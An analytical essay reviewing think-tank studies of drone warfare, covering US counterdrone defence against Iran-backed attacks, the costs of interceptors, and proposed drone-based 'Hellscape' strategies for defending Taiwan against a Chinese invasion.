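The Middle East offers some evidence about a richer military, mainly about how it defends against drones. From October 2023 to February 2024, Iran-backed militias attacked 13 American bases in Iraq, Syria and Jordan more than 170 times, most often with kamikaze drones. The attacks killed three service members and wounded 150. One Army brigade, which defended eight of the bases, shot down 93 of about 115 drones, or 81%. Most of the soldiers who shot them down were not air-defence specialists.

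The attacks usually involved one or two drones, and the largest involved five Shaheds arriving 15 minutes apart. A defence that stops each drone 81% of the time would stop all five only about a third of the time, and a simultaneous attack would be even harder to stop.

Detection was the soldiers' biggest problem. The drones followed programmed routes without transmitting anything, sometimes less than 100 feet up, and most of the radars had a range of only four miles. Soldiers had 30 seconds to two minutes to respond. Their 1990s software could require 14 menus and clicks before they fired, and at first they also had to identify each drone from its appearance or signals. The brigade relaxed that rule and let them engage anything that moved like an enemy drone where no American aircraft should be. This saved time but presumably increased the risk to friendly aircraft.

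Prototype weapons that had beaten imitation drones in American tests all failed against real ones. The most reliable weapon was the Coyote, a small jet-powered interceptor already in production. The worst attack, in January 2024, killed three service members at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan. They were the only service members who died in the campaign. Better interceptors would not have prevented the attack, because the radar detected the drone but the crew dismissed it as too far away, too slow, or possibly birds or trash.

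At sea, the Navy faced larger and more varied attacks but had much better defences. The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls parts of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023. American ships and aircraft shot down about 480 of their drones by January 2025. Only 18% of Houthi attacks caused damage, mainly to commercial ships, and none directly damaged an American warship.

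The Navy fired 240 air-defence missiles worth over $1 billion, an average of more than $4 million each. The total includes missiles fired at ballistic and cruise missiles as well as drones. Navy leaders say cost is secondary when sailors' lives are at risk, but a destroyer can't easily reload its missile tubes at sea, and the Navy secretary called stocks "dangerously low". Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest that the Navy consider using cheaper, shorter-range weapons against drones, which would mean letting the drones come closer.

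Good defences didn't end the fighting. The United States bombed more than 1,000 Houthi targets in the spring of 2025, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 6 May.

### What it costs to stop a drone

Pettyjohn and Campbell put the price of a Shahed-136 at $20,000 to $50,000. The last column of the table below compares that with the prices they give for American interceptors.

| Interceptor | Price each | Shaheds for the same money |
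|---|---|---|
| APKWS II guided rocket | $24,900 | 0.5 to 1.2 |
| Coyote | $126,500 | 2.5 to 6 |
| Stinger missile | $480,000 | 10 to 24 |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | $1,370,000 | 27 to 69 |
| SM-6 naval missile | $5,950,000 | 119 to 298 |

Of these, only the rocket comes close to breaking even, and only if the first one hits. Guns are cheaper, but not by as much as the price of one round suggests. A 20 mm round costs $80, and the Army's rapid-fire gun shoots 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, so a two-second burst costs $8,000 to $12,000. That is a good price for stopping a Shahed but a poor one for stopping a $2,000 quadcopter. Semafor observed that the United States and its allies in the Middle East were doing what Robert Work had warned about, firing million-dollar missiles at $20,000 drones.

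The Pentagon had spent heavily without fixing this. Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that it planned to spend about $7.4 billion in 2025 on systems that could help against drones, up from $4.8 billion in 2015. They say spending more than doubled, but those figures show a 54% rise. Spending peaked at over $11 billion in 2018, after Islamic State had used quadcopters to bomb troops in Iraq. The totals include weapons built mainly for other purposes, such as the Patriot air-defence system, which accounted for $2 billion of the 2018 total.

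Army spending on defenses specifically against small drones fell from $302 million in 2019 to about $70 million over the next two years, then reached $760 million in 2022. Even so, the Army bought only 172 Coyote interceptors in 2022 and 203 in 2023. Each of its nine planned counterdrone batteries would have 60 to 80 Coyotes ready to fire, with four on each of its 15 to 20 launchers. The armed services also spent $3.3 billion over ten years on laser and microwave weapons without getting any into full operation.

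### Recommendations and response

Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to be far more dangerous than the militias or the Houthis. In 2024 its military ordered a million kamikaze drones for delivery by 2026, and it is developing autonomous swarms. They think American defences can cope with modest numbers of today's drones but would quickly fail against a large swarm, or against cheap drones arriving with advanced missiles. This forecast is partly an assumption, because their tabletop exercise on Taiwan assumed from the start that China had already invested heavily in such drones.

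For immediate use, they recommend guns, guided rockets, more Coyotes, and shelters and nets to limit the damage from drones that get through. They want every unit able to defend itself, including while moving, and they want the Pentagon to test prototypes against realistic targets. For later attacks, they recommend AI that speeds up defenders' decisions, sensors that emit no signals, and the high-power microwaves that Scharre had discussed in 2015.

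The fighting in Iraq and the Red Sea supports most of the immediate advice. There is much less evidence for microwave weapons, which work only within a few kilometres, can damage friendly electronics and had undergone few realistic trials, although one system did well in an exercise in the Philippines in May 2025. The recommendations also have no overall price and include few hard choices, apart from a suggestion that the Army move money from lasers to microwaves. In July 2026, according to Small Wars Journal, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that counterdrone defence could cost $7.4 billion, which is separate from the identical spending figure for 2025.

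In August 2025, a month before the report came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a task force to field drone defences quickly. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave base commanders more authority to act against drones.

*America Isn't Ready for a Drone War*, a CNAS commentary by Pettyjohn and Campbell published on 12 February 2026, cites a laser test near El Paso, Texas, that was part of an effort to shoot down drug cartels' drones. Confusion between the Pentagon and the Federal Aviation Administration led to what they called the longest airspace closure since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The episode is stronger evidence of poor coordination between agencies than of a shortage of weapons, though it also shows how awkward lasers are to use near civilian aircraft.

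Sixteen days later the United States was at war with Iran. *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that Iran launched over 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles at countries in the region in 39 days. That is about 113 drones a day, nearly as many as the Army brigade had faced in its worst four months. Some American bases in the Middle East have since adopted counterdrone methods from Ukraine, according to Zagorodnyuk.

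Seven American service members died in the war, and Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft and hit several radars. These losses fit the warning about large mixed attacks, although the figures don't separate the effects of drones from those of missiles. Pettyjohn and Campbell had defined a resilient force as one that can absorb attacks and continue its other missions. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes during the war, so Iran's drones and missiles caused losses but did not stop the air campaign.

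## Drones in a war over Taiwan

Most drones in Ukraine take off close to the front. To invade Taiwan, however, Chinese troops would have to cross about 110 miles of sea, and most of the American forces coming to stop them would start much further away. In CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), Pettyjohn, Dennis and Campbell examined how these distances would affect drone warfare. They concluded that if China invaded at that time, its forces would be better placed to use drones than American or Taiwanese forces.

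### Three methods

The first method was a dataset of military drone transfers between 1995 and 2023. The Filing Drawer's *droning on*, a newsletter about data, counts 633 transfers in it and says the real number is probably higher, because governments keep many arms deals secret. Israel and the United States once dominated the market and used that position to limit who got drones. Campbell (2024), in *CNAS Releases Open Source Dataset on Drone Proliferation*, attributes a dramatic increase in proliferation to Iran, China and Turkey starting to sell drones. Israel still leads in kamikaze drones, with 22 transfers compared with 17 for Iran and six for the United States, according to JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales study finds*.

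This is useful evidence about exports, but it has little bearing on an invasion of Taiwan. It doesn't show how many drones China keeps for itself, and it leaves out commercial drones, a market Chinese companies dominate.

The second method was a set of case studies of Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. In 2019 General Khalifa Haftar's forces, supported by Chinese-made drones, attacked Tripoli, and the UN-backed government barely held on. Turkey then sent the government TB2 drones and air defences, which let it control the sky over the city and drive the attackers back. In 2020 Azerbaijan used TB2s and Israeli drones to destroy Armenian air defences and hit troops behind the front in Nagorno-Karabakh. Many observers credited drones with Azerbaijan's victory.

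Pettyjohn, Dennis and Campbell reached the same conclusion as the Ukraine report, that drones had the most effect when they found targets for other weapons. It is impossible to tell from the war in Libya what drones achieve alone, because Turkey supplied air defences at the same time. All three wars were also fought mainly on land. Ukraine's use of drone boats in the Black Sea is the closest any of them came to an attack on an invasion fleet.

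The third method was a tabletop exercise on a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, meant to develop new ways of using drones. The report illustrates several of these as kill chains. When CNAS (2024) announced the report, it said one finding from the exercise was that geography puts the United States at a significant disadvantage.

An exercise like this can't predict who would win. CNAS describes its tabletop exercises as "expert elicitation", a way to draw out specialists' views. A single session can produce a good idea, but to learn how often it would work, the organisers would have to play the war many times, with fixed rules for losses and different assumptions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies ran 26 games for *Lights Out?*, its study of a Chinese blockade. Even games designed to test outcomes produce conflicting results. Kitchen's *Red Dragon Rising?*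 compares studies and wargames from 2016 to 2023, with results ranging from a swift Taiwanese surrender to a bloody Chinese failure.

### Distance and price

The 2024 report's central argument is about distance. The American base on Guam is more than 1,700 miles from Taiwan, and northern Luzon, in the Philippines, is about 400 miles away, according to *Study*, a Maritime Executive article on the launch event. A drone that flies that far needs more fuel and a larger airframe, so it costs more and the same budget buys fewer. China can launch small, cheap drones from protected bases on its own coast.

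China also had more drones. Pettyjohn told Wired that China had copied the large American models at lower cost, but that its many smaller drones were potentially more worrying (Keller 2024, *The Pentagon Is Planning a Drone ‘Hellscape’ to Defend Taiwan*). China's factories could replace losses quickly in a long war. Pettyjohn, Dennis and Campbell saw a warning in Ukraine, where Ukrainians kept inventing new methods but Russia copied them and built more drones.

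The argument about distance is very strong for Guam and weaker for Luzon. Russia regularly sends its cheap Shaheds further than 400 miles, so a similar American drone could reach the strait from the Philippines if the Philippine government allowed it and the launch crews survived. Their survival is doubtful, because in the separate exercise for "Countering the Swarm", American forces in the Philippines and on an outlying Japanese island struggled against sustained Chinese drone attacks, according to C-UAS Hub's *Think tank warns US is unprepared for mass drone threats*.

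### The 2024 recommendations

Pettyjohn, Dennis and Campbell advised the Pentagon to buy many "good enough" long-range drones and a smaller number of stealthy ones to find targets in defended airspace. They also wanted autonomous kamikaze drones for attacking ships. At the launch event, Pettyjohn said that because ships have fairly distinct signatures, such a drone could select and attack an enemy vessel on its own, without being given coordinates.

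Drones that recognise targets without an operator would get around jamming, and a ship at sea is easier to recognise than a tank in a town. But the Chinese military plans to carry some of its troops and supplies in civilian vessels. A ferry full of soldiers may look much like any other ferry, so someone would have to decide in advance which waters to treat as a battlefield.

"Swarms over the Strait" also advised Washington to have enough factory capacity to replace drones during a war, make more use of allies' manufacturers and speed up weapons sales to partners. It recommended changes to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a Cold War agreement that restricts exports of large drones. The paper says China and Turkey can sell more freely because they are outside the regime, but Turkey has belonged since 1997. It can sell the TB2 more freely because that drone is too small to fall under the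 strictest limits.

Taiwan's list drew more directly on the war in Ukraine. It included large numbers of FPV drones, kamikaze boats and underwater drones, and software to pass targets from drones to artillery crews. Taiwan would also need large stocks of shells and many drone pilots, and the report urged it to start training them at once.

The report's most delicate suggestion was that the United States consider placing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan before a war. This would largely remove the problem of distance. Delivering the drones after fighting began would tie up scarce transport aircraft and ships and expose them to attack. But China considers Taiwan part of its territory, and an American arsenal there could provoke the attack it was meant to deter. China could also try to destroy the stockpile in its opening strikes. The report leaves policymakers to weigh the military benefit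 against the geostrategic risk. Selling the drones to Taiwan would bring much of the same benefit with fewer American forces involved, though China also objects to arms sales.

### Two plans called "Hellscape"

Ten days before the report came out, the Washington Post published remarks by Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific. Paparo wanted to use classified weapons to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape". This would make the invaders "utterly miserable for a month", as FlightGlobal quotes him, and give other American forces time to arrive.

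In 2026 Pettyjohn and Campbell borrowed the name for a plan that Taiwan could carry out alone. They argued that American forces outside Taiwan would need longer-range drones and so would have fewer, while Taiwan could use cheap ones. They based the plan on a 2009 RAND proposal for four rings of defence and added tens of thousands of drones.

Taiwan's forces would first hide and survive the opening bombardment, without trying to stop most of the missiles. They would attack when the Chinese fleet began to cross the strait.

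| Layer | Distance from shore | Main weapons | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 80 to 40 km | Long-range kamikaze drones, drone boats, underwater drones, some cruise missiles | Damage ships, use up their interceptors, upset the timetable |
| Middle | 40 to 5 km | Mines laid by drones, salvos of 15 to 20 attack drones, anti-aircraft missiles that circle while looking for targets | Slow and scatter the landing craft |
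| Final run | Last 5 km | FPV drones, small bomber drones, guided rockets, short-range missiles | Destroy landing craft, which would come in waves of about 20 |
| Beach | Shoreline | FPV drones, mines, antitank missiles, armed ground robots | Trap the troops and hit craft as they unload |

Pettyjohn and Campbell assume that jamming would prevent Taiwan from tracking individual ships far out at sea. Weapons in the outer layer would therefore attack any ship they met. Near the shore, a soldier could choose a target by sight, and the drone would keep heading for it even if jamming cut the link.

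A note in the study estimates how many ships one raid by 100 Shahed-type drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would disable or sink. It multiplies the number of weapons by four probabilities: that a weapon works, that it gets through and hits a ship, that no other weapon has hit that ship, and that the hit disables or sinks it.

Drones: 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.5 ships

Missiles: 50 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 7.9 ships

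On these figures, putting one ship out of action takes 40 drones or about six missiles. Forty Shaheds cost $0.8 million to $2 million. Even at the higher price, missiles would be cheaper only if each cost less than about $315,000, and a Harpoon costs several times that. So the drones could be worth buying even though each one would probably fail.

But the probabilities are the authors' own estimates, and the drones might cost more than Shaheds. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that the camera guidance common in Ukraine probably wouldn't work at sea, so each drone would need a small radar seeker. The calculation also keeps each weapon's chance of getting through the same however many fly together. Drones may well exhaust the defences and help the missiles get through, which is the argument for a mixed raid, but this calculation doesn't test that.

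China has more than 140 major warships. If every raid disabled ten ships, as the first did, disabling that many would take 14 raids, with 1,400 drones and 700 missiles. Some weapons would also hit decoys and militia boats. But Taiwan wouldn't need to stop the whole fleet. One estimate in the study is that China's navy can land 19,000 troops in a single trip, compared with the 156,000 the Allies landed on the first day in Normandy. Each amphibious ship would have to cross several times, so losing one early would reduce every later wave.

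Pettyjohn and Campbell give prices for individual weapons but not for the whole plan. An interceptor drone costs about $15,000, and an antiship version of the Hellfire missile costs $50,000 to $100,000. They want Taiwan to spend less on equipment like the 66 F-16 fighters it moved to buy in 2019 for $8.1 billion. That sum would buy 162,000 drones at $50,000 each, not counting crews, launchers and storage. However, Taiwan also uses the fighters in peacetime to intercept Chinese aircraft that approach the island.

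Unlike the 2024 advice, the 2026 plan does not have Taiwan count on American help, so whether to place American drones on the island is mostly moot. The 2024 advice stressed networks that pass targets quickly from drones to artillery, but the newer plan assumes those networks will fail and uses more weapons to make up for worse aim. It also advises against firing artillery at the landing beaches, because the shells could clear Taiwan's own minefields.

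### Doubts about cheap drones in the strait

The plan works only if enough crews and launchers survive the bombardment. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that China could send at least 100 fighter sorties every two hours to hunt for them. They think Taiwan's mobile air defences could force those aircraft to keep their distance and stay only briefly. This seems reasonable if the defences last, but Taiwan would have to ration its missiles.

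Ukraine's experience may not carry over to the Taiwan Strait. The Institute for the Study of War's *A Defense of Taiwan with Ukrainian Characteristics* argues that some lessons apply directly, because a successful landing ends in ground combat, while others need major adaptation. It also lists the success of modern air defences against large, complex attacks among the war's main lessons. Chinese warships would have strong defences. The Snake Island Institute's *The Black Sea Blueprint for Taiwan* favours drone boats but warns that Taiwan would need large numbers to overwhelm those defences and hasn't solved the industrial and logistical problems.

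In *Aquatic Tiger*, Garlauskas (2026) judged long-range underwater drones useful but not decisive in an Atlantic Council wargame. They helped with pre-conflict surveillance, mine countermeasures and attacks in narrow passages, but were vulnerable in the shallow, confined waters of the Taiwan Strait. The game examined American use of long-range drones, so it is a weaker test of small ones launched from Taiwan's beaches.

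Cheap drones would help the attacker too. Small Wars Journal's *The Perfect Swarm* (2026) argues that China could send millions of them to overwhelm T-Dome, the air-defence system Taiwan announced in October 2025, and clear the way for more powerful weapons. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda still think drones can favour the defender if Taiwan buys them economically, can keep producing them and adapts its doctrine.

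China might also blockade Taiwan instead of attempting a landing. The CSIS blockade study found that China could do serious harm by cutting Taiwan's energy supplies, though at considerable risk of a wider war. Most weapons in the Hellscape plan would be of limited use against a blockade that stayed more than 80 km offshore.

### Influence and purchases

The defence press covered the 2024 report widely, mostly relaying its findings with little criticism. USNI News' *‘Hellscape’ Swarms Could Be as Cost Effective Taiwan Defense, Says Report* (2024) used Paparo's word "Hellscape" in its headline more than a year and a half before CNAS published its own Hellscape plan.

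Decisions that either government took because of CNAS are much harder to find. The US Air Force had already included a swarm of small drones in a 2020 wargame about Taiwan, according to The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*. In the summer of 2022, Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, received a 77-page briefing that said drones had helped Ukraine offset Russia's advantages and called for a crash programme to catch up with China, according to a 2023 Reuters story in the Taipei Times.

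The Pentagon's Replicator programme also predates the 2024 report, so the report can't have inspired it. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the programme in August 2023, aiming to produce thousands of attritable autonomous systems in less than two years. It reportedly delivered hundreds by the deadline, a shortfall that supports the report's warning that the United States needed more capacity to build drones.

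Most of the influence that can be documented is that of others on CNAS. Pettyjohn and Campbell acknowledge drawing on RAND's four rings and Paparo's phrase "hellscape", and DSET, a Taiwanese research institute, guided the trip that helped shape their study. In 2024, Pettyjohn told Wired that Taiwan's defence community wasn't fully united behind the hellscape idea.

Taiwan's purchases have moved in the direction CNAS recommended. Around the time of the 2024 report, the United States cleared the sale of 291 Altius 600M-V and 720 Switchblade 300 kamikaze drones to Taiwan. President Lai Ching-te later proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion, about $40 billion, for 2026 to 2033. It would fund more than 200,000 aerial drones and over 1,000 drone boats, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan*. Focus Taiwan calls the government's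 plans "consistent with" the Hellscape study, which appeared after Lai had proposed the budget.

Pettyjohn and Campbell want more of that money to stay in Taiwan. They report that NT$900 billion is for American systems and NT$300 billion for Taiwanese ones. Taiwan can make only 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, about what Ukraine makes in a day and a half, and hopes to reach 180,000 a year by 2028. The proposed purchase averages about 25,000 a year over eight years, so factories of that size would need exports or further orders to stay busy.

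Taiwan also bans Chinese parts from its military drones. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean research school, estimates that Taiwan had become 70% to 80% self-sufficient in components by 2023–24. The ban makes supplies more secure but more expensive. Pettyjohn said in 2024 that most of the FPV drones in Ukraine used Chinese components and that Ukraine had found no alternative at a comparable price. Taiwan's FPV drones will probably cost more than the Ukrainian ones that made the idea attractive.

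China is also developing drone swarms. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), from the American research organisation CNA, examined Chinese writings from 2019 to 2024 and found that China's military was testing swarms for possible use in an invasion of Taiwan, partly because it feared American progress with drones.

The Taipei Times (2026) reports an estimate that China has also converted more than 500 old J-6 fighters into drones, which can serve as attack aircraft or training targets. A display at a Chinese air show listed an automatic flight control system and terrain-matching navigation among the changes, but no equipment for coordinating with other aircraft. In an invasion, the converted J-6s would probably add to the number of attacking aircraft and force Taiwan to use interceptors on them, without being a swarm in Scharre's sense.
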